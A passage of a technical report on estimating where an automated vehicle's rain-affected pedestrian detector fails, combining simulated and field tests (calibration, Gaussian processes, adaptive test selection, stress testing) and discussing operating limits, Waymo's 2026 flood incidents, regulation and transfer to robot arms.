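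Both combinations give 5.5% at 15 mm/h, so the choice between them doesn't matter for rain rates between those measured. This is consistent with *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017), which describes the method as unstable for finding a simulator's settings but more robust for predicting the real response. Above 20 mm/h, however, the explanation matters. An engineer who believes the simulated drops scatter too little light will expect the gap to keep growing, while one who blames a film of water on the glass may expect it to level off once the glass is fully wet.

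According to *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), leaving out the discrepancy often biases the calibrated settings, because they then compensate for the model's faults. The review recommends comparing several outputs or operating conditions at once. For a detector, a tester could run the same scenes with a clean, covered windscreen and with an exposed one. If the gap disappears with the covered windscreen, water on the exposed one is the likely cause.

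A small discrepancy in mild conditions is weak evidence that it will be small in severe ones. In an example from *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), the estimated discrepancy of an epidemic simulator was almost zero with 20 weeks of field data, but data up to week 42 showed that the simulator kept predicting infections after the epidemic had ended. A rain simulator that performs well up to 20 mm/h could similarly fail at 40 mm/h.

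Li and Xiong report more success with extrapolation. They predicted how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in their training data, with much greater accuracy than existing methods. But to get a unique answer, their method fixes the average discrepancy over part of the tested range, by default at zero. In the rain example, that default would give θ = 0.3 and put the boundary at 30 mm/h, which would be wrong if the gap came from a film of water that stops growing. Li and Xiong also cite Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's 2014 result that reliable extrapolation requires meaningful information about the discrepancy. For a detector, that information has to cover both the neural network's response and the physics of rain.

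### A band instead of a line

Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled the discrepancy with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested condition from results at similar conditions. It also gives a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the data. A common choice for the similarity of two rain rates *R* and *R′* is

e^(−(R − R′)² / (2ℓ²))

The length-scale ℓ sets how far a measurement influences predictions at nearby values. If ℓ is 10 mm/h, the similarity between results at 20 and 30 mm/h is 0.61, but between results at 20 and 45 mm/h it is 0.04.

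Suppose the tester applies this model to the three discrepancies, with ℓ at 10 mm/h, an initial standard deviation of 2 points and no noise in the field results. The best estimate of the boundary is then 44 mm/h, close to the uncorrected figure that the field results had ruled out. This happens because the model assumes by default that the average discrepancy is zero, so its correction shrinks towards zero beyond the data.

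The 95% band is more informative than the best estimate. Its upper edge reaches a miss rate of 10% at about 27 mm/h and its lower edge at about 65 mm/h. This range includes 30 and 35 mm/h, but not the 22 mm/h at which the wipers were overloaded, because the model assumes the miss rate changes smoothly with rain rate. The band also depends on the chosen length-scale and standard deviation, and three field results are far too few to check those choices.

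Random variation in the field results widens the band further. Suppose each field miss rate comes from 200 independent encounters, with 5, 8 and 14 misses. The 95% interval for the miss rate at 20 mm/h, where there were 14 misses, runs from about 4% to 11.5%, so the detector may already be beyond its limit there. Even if testers knew that the discrepancy is proportional to the rain rate, they could place the boundary only between about 20 and 56 mm/h.

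Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) show in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* that the estimated boundary depends on the choice of tests. They simulated a car approaching the end of a traffic jam and varied its speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the radar's angle of view. They then used a Gaussian process to estimate which combinations end in a collision. With 90 training runs each, two ways of spreading the tests gave boundaries up to 4.5 units apart, on a scale that mixes km/h and degrees. With 900 runs each, the greatest distance fell to 1.25. The estimated boundary was least certain near the edges of the tested range. They treated the simulator as correct and left out sensor uncertainty, so field tests of a detector would need even more runs for the same precision.

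### Choosing the next test near the boundary

A good next test is one whose outcome is uncertain and could move the boundary. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, review several rules for choosing it. One of them, called straddle, gives each possible test the score

score = 1.96 × standard deviation − |predicted miss rate − limit|

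The tester runs the test with the highest score. The table applies the rule to the Gaussian process from the example.

| Rain rate (mm/h) | Predicted miss rate | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 0 | −6.0 |
| 30 | 8.3% | 1.4 points | 1.1 |
| 45 | 10.1% | 2.0 points | 3.8 |
| 60 | 13.0% | 2.0 points | 0.9 |

The rule selects 45 mm/h. If the field miss rate there is 14.5%, the boundary must lie lower, and the rule next selects a test near 30 mm/h. A rule based only on the standard deviation would give 60 mm/h the same priority as 45 mm/h, although the detector has probably failed well below 60 mm/h. The rule is easier to follow in a rain hall or under sprinklers, because testers can't control the rain rate in natural weather.

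In the wiper example, the miss rate jumps from 7.6% to 10.6%, so no rain rate gives a miss rate of exactly 10%. Betti and colleagues point out that a boundary between passing and failing can exist even when the measured value never equals the limit, and that a smooth Gaussian process tends to blur the jump and misplace the boundary. They instead train a classifier to separate passes from failures and choose new tests along its decision boundary.

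As *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) notes, a classifier needs examples of both passes and failures, and a good detector may produce few failures. Betti and colleagues also assume that a test always gives the same result under the same conditions. Near its limit, a detector misses one pedestrian in ten, so a single encounter can't show which side of the limit a rain rate falls on. The tester would have to repeat each condition many times and classify it by its miss rate.

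Concentrating on a known boundary can also leave another one undiscovered. Some methods choose tests by their entropy, which measures uncertainty about the outcome:

H = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the condition is beyond the limit, and *H* is largest when *p* is one half. *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes* (2023) warns that a search that always tests the condition with the highest entropy never returns to fill in neglected areas. A search that starts near the rain boundary might therefore never test light rain with a low sun, where the detector may also fail. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) stresses that estimating a failure probability afterward requires finding every separate failure region.

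The tester also has to decide whether the next test should be real or simulated. Marques, Lam and Willcox (2018), in *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources*, present an algorithm, CLoVER, that makes both decisions together. It treats each cheap source as the trusted one plus a bias that varies with the conditions, as Kennedy and O'Hagan do for a single simulator. For every possible test on every source, it calculates

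expected reduction in uncertainty about the boundary / cost of the test

and runs the test with the highest value. To learn the biases, it needs some paired tests, in which all sources run under the same conditions.

In an artificial example, one evaluation of the trusted source counted as 1 unit of effort, and evaluations of two biased copies counted as 0.01 and 0.001. In one run, CLoVER used the trusted source 17 times, including ten paired tests at the start, and each copy 68 times. Over 100 repeats, the median effort was 18.1 units, compared with 38.0 for the trusted source alone. CLoVER therefore needed about half as many trusted evaluations, but the conditions were favourable because the biases were smooth waves and the results had no noise. A rain simulator's bias may change abruptly, and misses in field trials are always noisy.

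### Searching for rain that causes a failure

To find defects, a tester can have software search for rain that makes the detector fail. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm disturbs the system step by step and looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied this method to lidar in simulated rain. They added the rain to 123 clear-weather nuScenes scenes using LISA, the lidar weather simulator described earlier.

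The tested system had three stages. A detector, PointPillars, detected objects in each lidar scan, a tracker linked them over time, and a third program predicted where each vehicle would go. A tracking failure meant that the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. A prediction failure meant that even the best of the five most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. Failures that also occurred without rain did not count.

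The search received a reward of log *p* at each step, where *p* was the probability of that step's disturbance under the rain model. It received a large penalty if the scene ended without a failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence that causes a failure has the highest total reward. Delecki and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 iterations per scene and compared the results with those of a random search of the same length.

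| Available rain rates | Scenes with a failure, adaptive search | Scenes with a failure, random search |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30 and 40 mm/h | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5, 10 and 15 mm/h | 31.7% | 22.1% |

All of these were tracking failures, because the system lost track of the vehicles before it could mispredict their paths. When only prediction failures counted, the adaptive search found them in 29.3% of scenes and the random search in 21.9%. In one example, simulated rain made a car in the next lane appear to turn into the test car's path, although the other car was driving straight ahead. A vehicle acting on this prediction might brake hard for no reason.

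The adaptive search, which looks for likely failures, finds more plausible ones than an adversarial attack that deletes the laser points the detector relies on most. The attack caused failures in 69.1% of scenes, but it removed about 200 times as large a share of the affected vehicle's points as the adaptive search did in heavy rain. Delecki and colleagues consider such severe local damage unlikely in the real world. "Likely" here means likely under LISA's model of rain, and the results provide no evidence about failures caused by water on the lidar's cover.

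The percentages in the table are shares of scenes in which a search found at least one failure, although Delecki and colleagues call them failure rates. If one random rain sequence in 1,000 made the system fail, a search that tried 2,000 sequences per scene would find a failure in about 86% of scenes. The chance of failure in a single drive through each scene would still be 0.1%.

Other methods use a simulator that needs little compute to guide the search in one that needs more. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), failures from the simpler simulator serve as starting points in the more detailed one, and the search discards those that don't recur there. *SimFusion* (2026) trains a classifier to predict where two driving simulators will agree, and runs the more compute-intensive one selectively. In tests with four simulators, this found more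 failures than using either a single simulator or a learned substitute. However, two simulators can agree and both be wrong about real driving, for example if neither models water on the windscreen.

### A search that can also give a rate

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) developed BAMS at Waymo to look for failures and estimate their frequency (*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*). They used 44,911 recorded driving segments, each with 32 simulated continuations. A segment counted as a failure if the lower quartile of time to collision across its 32 continuations was at most 0.43 seconds. They chose this threshold so that 1% of segments, about 450, were failures.

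The full test used all 32 continuations of a segment, and the reduced test used only five. A Gaussian process predicted the time to collision from 12 numbers describing the segment, and a separate discrepancy term represented the error of the reduced test. BAMS then chose the tests that would reduce the average of *p*(1 − *p*) most per continuation used, where *p* is the predicted probability that a segment fails. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, and the average is taken over all recorded segments, so the method favours uncertain situations that occur often.

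After a search that took as much effort as 50 full tests, BAMS gave every segment a score of *p* to the power 2.5. It then drew about 2,250 segments for full tests, with higher-scoring segments more likely to be drawn. This sample contained 51% of all failures, compared with about 5% for a random sample of the same size. Because the probability of drawing each segment is known, the importance weights described earlier turn the sample into an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The estimate remains unbiased even if the Gaussian process is wrong, though it may then be less precise.

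Sinha and colleagues report that the variance of this estimate was 15 times smaller than with random sampling. That overstates the advantage, because their random baseline drew segments with random scores, which adds noise. An ordinary random sample of 2,250 segments would have a relative variance of about (1 − 0.01) / (0.01 × 2,250), or 0.044. BAMS achieved 0.0085, which is still about five times smaller.

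The faster tests were noisier than the slower ones, but both kinds came from the same simulator and so modelled the same physics. The experiment therefore shows that BAMS can save simulation time, but it doesn't show that BAMS can correct a sim-to-real gap.

### Looking for different failures with paired tests

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which simulation can be wrong and each real test is expensive. The method has to avoid wasting real tests on failures that occur only in simulation and on repeats of a failure the tester already knows.

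1. The tester runs a small initial set of scenarios on the real system and trains a surrogate, a neural network that predicts how severe a failure each scenario will cause.
2. The program groups the tested scenarios into clusters and gives every available scenario a diversity score. The score is high if the scenario is far from all clusters or lies between several of them. The program keeps the scenarios with the highest scores.
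3. For each of these, it predicts the severity of a real failure. It averages the surrogate's predictions for similar scenarios and corrects this average with simulated results, using the control-variate formula from the previous section.
4. It discards every scenario whose predicted severity is below a chosen threshold.
5. It divides the rest into as many clusters as there are tests in the next batch, and selects the scenario nearest the centre of each.
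6. The tester runs the selected scenarios on the real system, adds the results to the data and retrains the surrogate. Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out.

The diversity score in step 2 is a mutual information, a measure of how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another:

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

*Z* is the scenario's cluster, which can be "new". *R* records whether the scenario extends the tested area, and *H* is entropy. If the tester has already examined many pedestrians with umbrellas in daylight, another one gets a low score and a cyclist at night gets a high one, whether or not the detector is likely to miss the cyclist. Step 4 then removes the cyclist scenario if its predicted severity is too low.

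In the earlier control-variate estimator, real results anchor the average. Step 3 uses the surrogate's predictions instead, so the correction can reduce random error but not the surrogate's bias. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the surrogate may be biased in practice, because its training data come from scenarios that the search selected. The predictions can therefore help choose the next test but cannot replace it.

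The group tested the method on four tasks, two of which compared a simulation with real data. In one of these, the detector processed real KITTI images and their synthetic copies from the Virtual KITTI dataset. The failure score measured how poorly its detections covered the labelled vehicles. The table shows the results of removing parts of the method. The two middle columns give failures as shares, presumably of the tested scenarios. Coverage measures how far apart the failures lie in the space of scenario descriptions.

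| Version | Failure score of at least 0.5 | Failure score of at least 0.7 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Without synthetic images, same number of samples | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Without the diversity score | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Without the diversity score or batch clustering | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Diversity score only | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Synthetic images helped the search find moderate failures, raising their share from 0.14 to 0.24. They also raised the surrogate's recall of real failures from 0.18 to 0.49. The surrogate still missed about half of them, and recall doesn't measure how many false warnings it gave. Parashar and colleagues describe the benefit as nearly 70% higher coverage of meaningful failure modes, but that percentage matches the increase in moderate failures, not the change in the coverage score, which was small.

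Dropping the diversity score raised the share of moderate failures from 0.24 to 0.30, but the failures were more alike. That version might suit a developer who needs many examples of one defect to retrain a detector, but the full method would be better for finding out what else could go wrong. The results don't support a firm ranking on the most severe failures. Shares of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would mean three, two and one failures in 100 tests, so a single chance result could change the order.

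The correlation between synthetic results and the surrogate's predictions was about 0.5 on KITTI. On nuPlan, the collection of driving scenarios that Luo and colleagues had also used, it was about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred. The nuPlan test that needed fewer resources replayed a recorded drive, while the other let the planner control the simulated car. A control variate can remove at most 25% of the variance at a correlation of 0.5, and about 2% at 0.15.

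The simulated results thus added little on nuPlan. Failures made up 32% of the selected scenarios with them and 35% without them. Coverage was 0.98 with them, compared with 0.95, a difference smaller than the variation between repeats. Parashar and colleagues see some benefit in the wider coverage of severe failures, which was 0.87 compared with 0.81, but the ranges of these scores overlap too. Most of the method's advantage over random testing, which found failures in 21 to 23% of scenarios, must therefore come from the surrogate and the choice of tests.

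The other real-world comparison used a four-legged robot that had to follow commanded speeds. In runs of 30 real tests, the method found failures in 60% of tests and BAMS in 50%. The method found the most severe failures in 20% of tests, and BAMS found none. Each was run only twice, so these differences are also uncertain. Some failures came from the test area, because at high commanded speeds the robot reached the surrounding cardboard boxes and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. A search will find weaknesses in the test site as well as in the system, so somebody has to examine each failure before counting it as a defect.

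The coverage score can't replace that examination, because the distance between two scenarios doesn't show whether their failures have different causes. If a drop on the windscreen hides one pedestrian by day and another at night, the two failures may lie far apart but need the same repair. Two pedestrians on the same street in the same rain may have almost identical descriptions, yet the detector misses one because of an umbrella and the other because of a reflection. Parashar and colleagues accept that the method depends on descriptions that capture the differences relevant to behaviour. For rain tests, these would probably need to include details like clothing, glare and water on the glass, which driving datasets rarely record.

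### Why search results are not a failure rate

Suppose a search selects 100 field tests and the detector fails in 24 of them. That 24% failure rate depends on the search as well as the detector. A better search would find more failures in the same detector, and a longer one might find fewer per test once it has used up the failures that are easy to find. If an updated detector then fails in 30 of 100 selected tests, it may be worse than the old one, or the search may have had more data on where the detector fails.

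Tests from a search can help to locate the boundary if the search chose only the conditions that the boundary describes. If a tester sets the rain rate to 30 mm/h and the distance to 30 metres, and leaves the pedestrian and the individual drops to chance, the outcome is a fair sample for those conditions. The straddle rule chooses only such conditions, so its results can be used directly to fit the miss rate. Adaptive stress testing also selects the random effects of the drops, so its failures at 30 mm/h cannot be used to estimate how often the detector fails at that rain rate. A search that favours pedestrians in dark coats causes a similar error, unless clothing is one of the conditions in the model.

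To calculate an overall failure rate from selected tests, the tester needs to know each scenario's probability of selection. Sinha and colleagues know it because they draw segments at random with stated probabilities. Parashar and colleagues select the scenario nearest the centre of each cluster, so most scenarios have no chance of selection in a given round, and no weighting can correct for the ones left out. The selected scenarios are also unsuitable as pairs for the control-variate estimate of a failure rate, because those pairs must represent normal operation.

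The simplest solution is to divide the field encounters between the search and random sampling. With 400 encounters available, a tester might let the search choose 300 and draw 100 at random from normal operation. If the detector misses nobody in the random encounters, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3%. Finding no misses in the other 300 would be encouraging, since the search targeted likely failures, but it would not lower that limit to 1%, because the search may not have covered the conditions in which the detector fails.

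## From an estimated boundary to an operating limit

Testing gives an estimate of the boundary with an uncertainty band around it. A car in a storm needs an operating limit, a rain rate at which it slows down, stops or doesn't set out. The best estimate of the boundary is a poor choice for that limit, because a car driving in rain just below the estimate has almost an even chance of being past the true boundary.

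### Uncertain rain and an uncertain boundary

The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory observe that most discussions of this problem treat the boundary as known and focus on how likely the weather is to cross it. They consider the uncertainty in the boundary equally important. They compare this to a long drive through many speed limits, with signs missing along part of the route. A driver trying to stay within the limit on that part would gain little from a better speedometer and more from a few extra signs.

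In an invented example, testers put a detector's boundary at 40 mm/h, with a standard deviation of 6. The car measures 30 mm/h of rain, with a standard deviation of 4. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, the gap between the boundary and the true rain rate averages 10 mm/h, with a standard deviation of √(6² + 4²), or 7.2. The car is outside its boundary when that gap is negative:

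chance of being outside = Φ(−10 / 7.2) ≈ 8%

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table shows the effect better information would have. Its last column gives the highest reading at which the chance of being outside is still about 1%.

| Improvement | Combined standard deviation | Chance of being outside at a reading of 30 mm/h | Highest reading for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
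| None | 7.2 | 8% | 23 mm/h |
| Rain measurement error halved | 6.3 | 6% | 25 mm/h |
| Rain measurement perfect | 6.0 | 5% | 26 mm/h |
| Boundary error halved | 5.0 | 2% | 28 mm/h |

Halving the boundary error does more than a perfect rain sensor would, so this developer should consider running more trials first. If the two standard deviations were swapped, buying better rain sensors would help more. Sampling error falls with the inverse square root of the number of encounters, so halving it takes about four times as many, and the developer should weigh that cost too.

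More trials may be unable to halve the boundary error, because they don't reduce the part caused by drop size and other properties that rain rate doesn't capture. Suppose the 6 mm/h error combines a sampling error of 4.5 mm/h with a spread of 4 mm/h from those properties. Unlimited trials would then leave a boundary error of 4 mm/h, and the chance of being outside would fall to about 4%, not 2%.

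The 8% also needs careful interpretation because the two errors behave differently across a fleet. The rain measurement may be too high in one car and too low in the next, but every car with the same detector shares the error in the estimated boundary. If the real boundary is 28 mm/h, a car that measures 30 mm/h is beyond it about 69% of the time, and this applies to every car in every storm until somebody discovers the mistake.

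The calculation is slightly pessimistic in another respect. Heavy rain is rarer than light rain, so a reading of 30 mm/h comes from true rain just below 30 more often than from rain just above it. If the time spent above a given rain rate falls by 63% for every extra 10 mm/h, the most likely true rate is 28.4 mm/h, and the chance of being outside is about 5%.

### Carrying the remaining uncertainty into simulation

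The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory expect that spending more on physical testbeds will eventually bring no further benefit. They propose that simulation should then be used to work out how the remaining uncertainty affects safety. The simulator has to turn uncertain inputs into a stated level of confidence, especially near the boundary. The people who run the testbeds have to describe their uncertainty in a form the simulator can use to generate many different scenarios.

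For the reading of 30 mm/h, a tester could draw 10,000 combinations of true rain rate, drop sizes and detector response from their estimated distributions, simulate an encounter for each, and count the misses. About 800 of the runs would lie beyond the boundary, but some would have much higher miss rates than others. If the miss rate rises smoothly, a car 1 mm/h beyond a 10% boundary might miss 10.3% of pedestrians. If the wipers can no longer clear the glass at that point, it might miss far more. The share of runs beyond the boundary would be 8% in both cases, but the simulation would count more misses in the second.

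Any error in the simulator affects all 10,000 runs, so the tester should repeat them under different assumptions about the sim-to-real gap. In the earlier example, changing these assumptions moved the boundary between 22 and 35 mm/h. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory offer their proposal as guidance for discussion and don't demonstrate it on a real vehicle.

### What a car can do near its limit, and what it costs

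The simplest response is a safety margin. In the example, a developer who accepts a 1% chance of being outside the boundary sets the limit at 23 mm/h instead of 40. If it rains harder than 40 mm/h for 10 hours a year, and the time above each rate falls as before, the lower limit takes the car off the road for about 55 hours a year. Extra trials that halved the boundary error would raise the limit to 28 mm/h and recover about 22 of those hours. The developer can use that gain to estimate what the extra trials are worth.

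A car can also slow down, which raises the boundary itself. On a wet road, the car described at the start of the report needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 13 metres from 30 km/h. The invented formula from the previous section puts the boundary at 900/*d* mm/h, where *d* is the distance to the pedestrian. If the detector must report the pedestrian at the stopping distance, slowing down raises the boundary from 29 to 69 mm/h. The 69 is unreliable because it is far beyond the example's field data, but the boundary does rise as the car slows. At 30 km/h instead of 50, the journey takes two thirds longer, so each car can complete up to 40% fewer trips. A slow car on a fast road may also be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

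Neither response helps if the car can't detect that it has crossed its limit. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory distinguish explicit awareness, in which the car has information about the current weather, from implicit awareness, in which it detects that its sensors are compromised. A monitor for implicit awareness could, for example, compare the strength of lidar echoes from road signs with their usual strength. It would probably have detected the problem on the evening at Cardington when condensation seems to have weakened the lidar signal. But it would not reveal that a detector had failed to recognise a pedestrian under an umbrella in a clear image.

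Monitors also raise false alarms. If a monitor checks the sensors once a minute for 16 hours a day and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, each car makes about one needless stop a day. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about one a day across a fleet of 1,000 cars, if false alarms are independent. A smear on the lens would break that assumption because it would still be there a minute later. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response to a real problem by a minute, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 830 metres.

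Once a car recognises that it is outside its limits, it can perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. This leaves the passenger stuck, and also the traffic behind if the car finds no safe place. A storm makes this worse because it affects many cars at once. If 500 cars have to stop and 2% of them cannot leave the traffic lane, ten cars block traffic while emergency services are busy.

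An operator can avoid these stops by suspending the service before the storm arrives. This reduces availability the most, because it removes every car from the whole area, including streets that stay dry, and because forecasts are often wrong. Suppose each suspension lasts 24 hours, and rain exceeds the limit during only one in four, for two hours. The operator then loses 96 hours of service for every two hours of unsafe driving it avoids.

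### The flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo's flood recall shows why limits on detection are not enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reports that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month. Nobody was injured in either incident.

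The encounter on 20 April would have passed a test of the detector, because the car detected the hazard in time to slow down. The software failed afterwards, when it kept the car going. Even an accurate map of the conditions in which the car can detect water would not have revealed this defect. Only a test of the whole driving system that checked whether the car stops for a flooded lane could have done so. Engineers could run such a test in a closed-loop simulator without losing a car, but somebody would have had to think of it, and the simulator would need a realistic model of how moving water affects a car.

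Stopping for all water also causes problems. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* describes a Waymo car that blocked a street in Austin in early May, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses said that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Deciding whether to stop involves the same trade-off as setting a detector's confidence threshold. A more cautious setting keeps some cars out of deep water but makes others block traffic at shallow puddles. Reducing both errors would require better information, such as an estimate of the water's depth and speed.

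On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at additional times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect. The recall report gives no rain rate, forecast threshold or test result for the restrictions, so outsiders cannot judge how large a margin Waymo chose.

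The restrictions did not solve the problem. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta in May, and that the company paused its service there. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Waymo also paused service in Dallas and Houston during severe weather. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall report in early May, and no filing announcing it appears to have followed by late November.

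### The storms in San Francisco

On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets across the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), but it did not suspend the service until about 11 a.m. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that by then one car had blocked a flooded intersection and another sat disabled on a flooded boulevard. The mayor said at least five cars were stranded. One passenger told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that her car stopped at a flooded intersection and Waymo's staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

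A limit on rain rate might not have prevented this. Infobae reported 58.7 mm of rain in central San Francisco that day, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as the city's average for all of November. That averages 2.4 mm/h over 24 hours. Even if it had all fallen in six hours, the average would be about 10 mm/h, well below the 23 mm/h limit in the example. Some bursts were certainly heavier, but flooding depends on the total rainfall, the drains and the shape of the ground. A detector may therefore work perfectly in the rain on a street that is already impassable.

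Waymo resumed service the next morning and suspended it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before the storm. The company cited severe storm forecasts, "historic King Tides" (unusually high tides) and official advice to avoid travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo gave no date for resuming (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026), even though it was Thanksgiving week, one of the busiest for travel in the United States.

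World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reports that by the time this second suspension began, the forecast was for less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of. That doesn't make the suspension a mistake, because high tides could still flood low-lying streets with little or no rain. The service was closed because of several hazards, and rain measurements alone would not have justified keeping a car off the road.

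An official warning gives an operator a simpler trigger. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo paused its service there on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service. Forecasters issue such warnings for flooding itself, so they can account for rain that has already fallen. But a warning covers a wide area and may come after cars have set out with passengers, so the operator still needs a plan for getting those cars off the road.

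### What the rules ask of simulated tests

ISO 34503, published in 2023, sets out how to describe an operational design domain. According to the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory, it uses as few weather parameters as possible, partly so that people can read the description and partly because a vehicle's surroundings must be measurable wherever it drives. The standard affects simulated tests indirectly, since a simulated result at 30 mm/h of rainfall supports a declared limit of 30 mm/h only if both figures use the same averaging period and area. It does not specify how closely a simulator must match reality.

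The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory conclude that even a perfect simulator would need far more inputs than existing descriptions of operating domains contain. For example, a limit of 30 mm/h of rain doesn't specify drop sizes, so the tester should simulate the range of sizes found at that rate in the places where the car will operate.

UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, deals with simulators more directly, allowing manufacturers to use them for scenarios that are difficult to test on a track or road. Manufacturers must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario, and how its results correlate with physical tests. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026, so manufacturers may now face further requirements.

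In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes authorisation depend on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Its safety principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations and sets no accuracy standard for simulators. In 2025, the government planned to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

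A requirement that simulation correlate with physical tests can be met with a weak comparison. A manufacturer could show that average scores agree in real and simulated rain even though the detector misses different pedestrians in each. Requiring the simulator to be valid in each scenario makes this harder. Under that rule, a simulator that reproduces every missed pedestrian in heavy rain would still not count as evidence about whether the car stops at a flooded road.

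## Whether the approach transfers to other AI systems

The formulas for combining real and simulated tests aren't specific to rain, so in principle they apply to any system that people can test both in the real world and in simulation. But the approach relies on five conditions, which are harder to meet for robots and chatbots than for a pedestrian detector.

- The tester can measure the conditions of use, and the measurements put them in order of difficulty. A failure envelope needs this, because a boundary needs a scale to lie on.
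- The tester can run the same case in both sources. Without such pairs, nobody can check whether the simulator fails where the real system does.
- The definition of failure is clear and stays the same in both sources.
- The tester knows how often each condition occurs in use. An overall failure rate depends on this, although a boundary doesn't.
- The system responds to the same input in the same way in both sources, and in particular does not behave better because it is in a test.

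Even the detector doesn't fully meet all of them. Rain rate leaves out drop size, and none of the rain comparisons described earlier paired individual misses. But a miss is easy to define, weather services have decades of rainfall records, and the same network processes simulated images and runs on the road.

### Robot arms

A robot arm's policy is a network that turns camera images into movements. Tests on real hardware are slow because someone has to reset the objects and record the result after every run, so researchers typically report only 20 to 40 trials. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from such small samples with SureSim, a method that applies prediction-powered inference, the correction described earlier, to robot trials.

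The group collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from a single photograph, and copied the robot, cameras and table into a simulator. Each estimate used 60 paired tests and up to 700 or 2,100 extra simulated tests with objects from a public collection. A test scored 0 if the robot grasped nothing and 1 if it put the object in the right place, with partial credit in between. One of the two policies had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The other, π0, is a general-purpose robot model that the group trained further on seven objects.

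| Policy and starting positions | Correlation, real and simulated | Variance of real scores | Variance of real-minus-simulated differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160. Reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken about 80 objects. Each object's score averages five robot runs, so the simulations saved roughly 100 runs. They helped even though the simulator's average score was wrong, at 0.19 against 0.25 on the real robot, because the paired real and simulated results correct for that error.

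Judging by the variances in the first row, the saving could have been nearly half. SureSim gains less because its intervals are wider, which is needed to guarantee that they stay valid for small samples, whatever the shape of the data. Badithela and colleagues compared them on artificial data with the control-variate intervals from Sim2Val. The Sim2Val intervals were sometimes narrower, but mostly when they contained the true value less often than they should have.

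In the last row of the table, simulation did not help. π0 scored 0.98 on average from the three easier positions, so the real results hardly varied and there was almost nothing for the simulator to predict. Subtracting its results only added noise. When the tests included a fourth, harder position, the correlation rose to 0.59, probably in large part because that position was hard in the simulator too. A simulator becomes less useful for measuring a system as the system improves, which also applies to a detector that rarely misses anyone.

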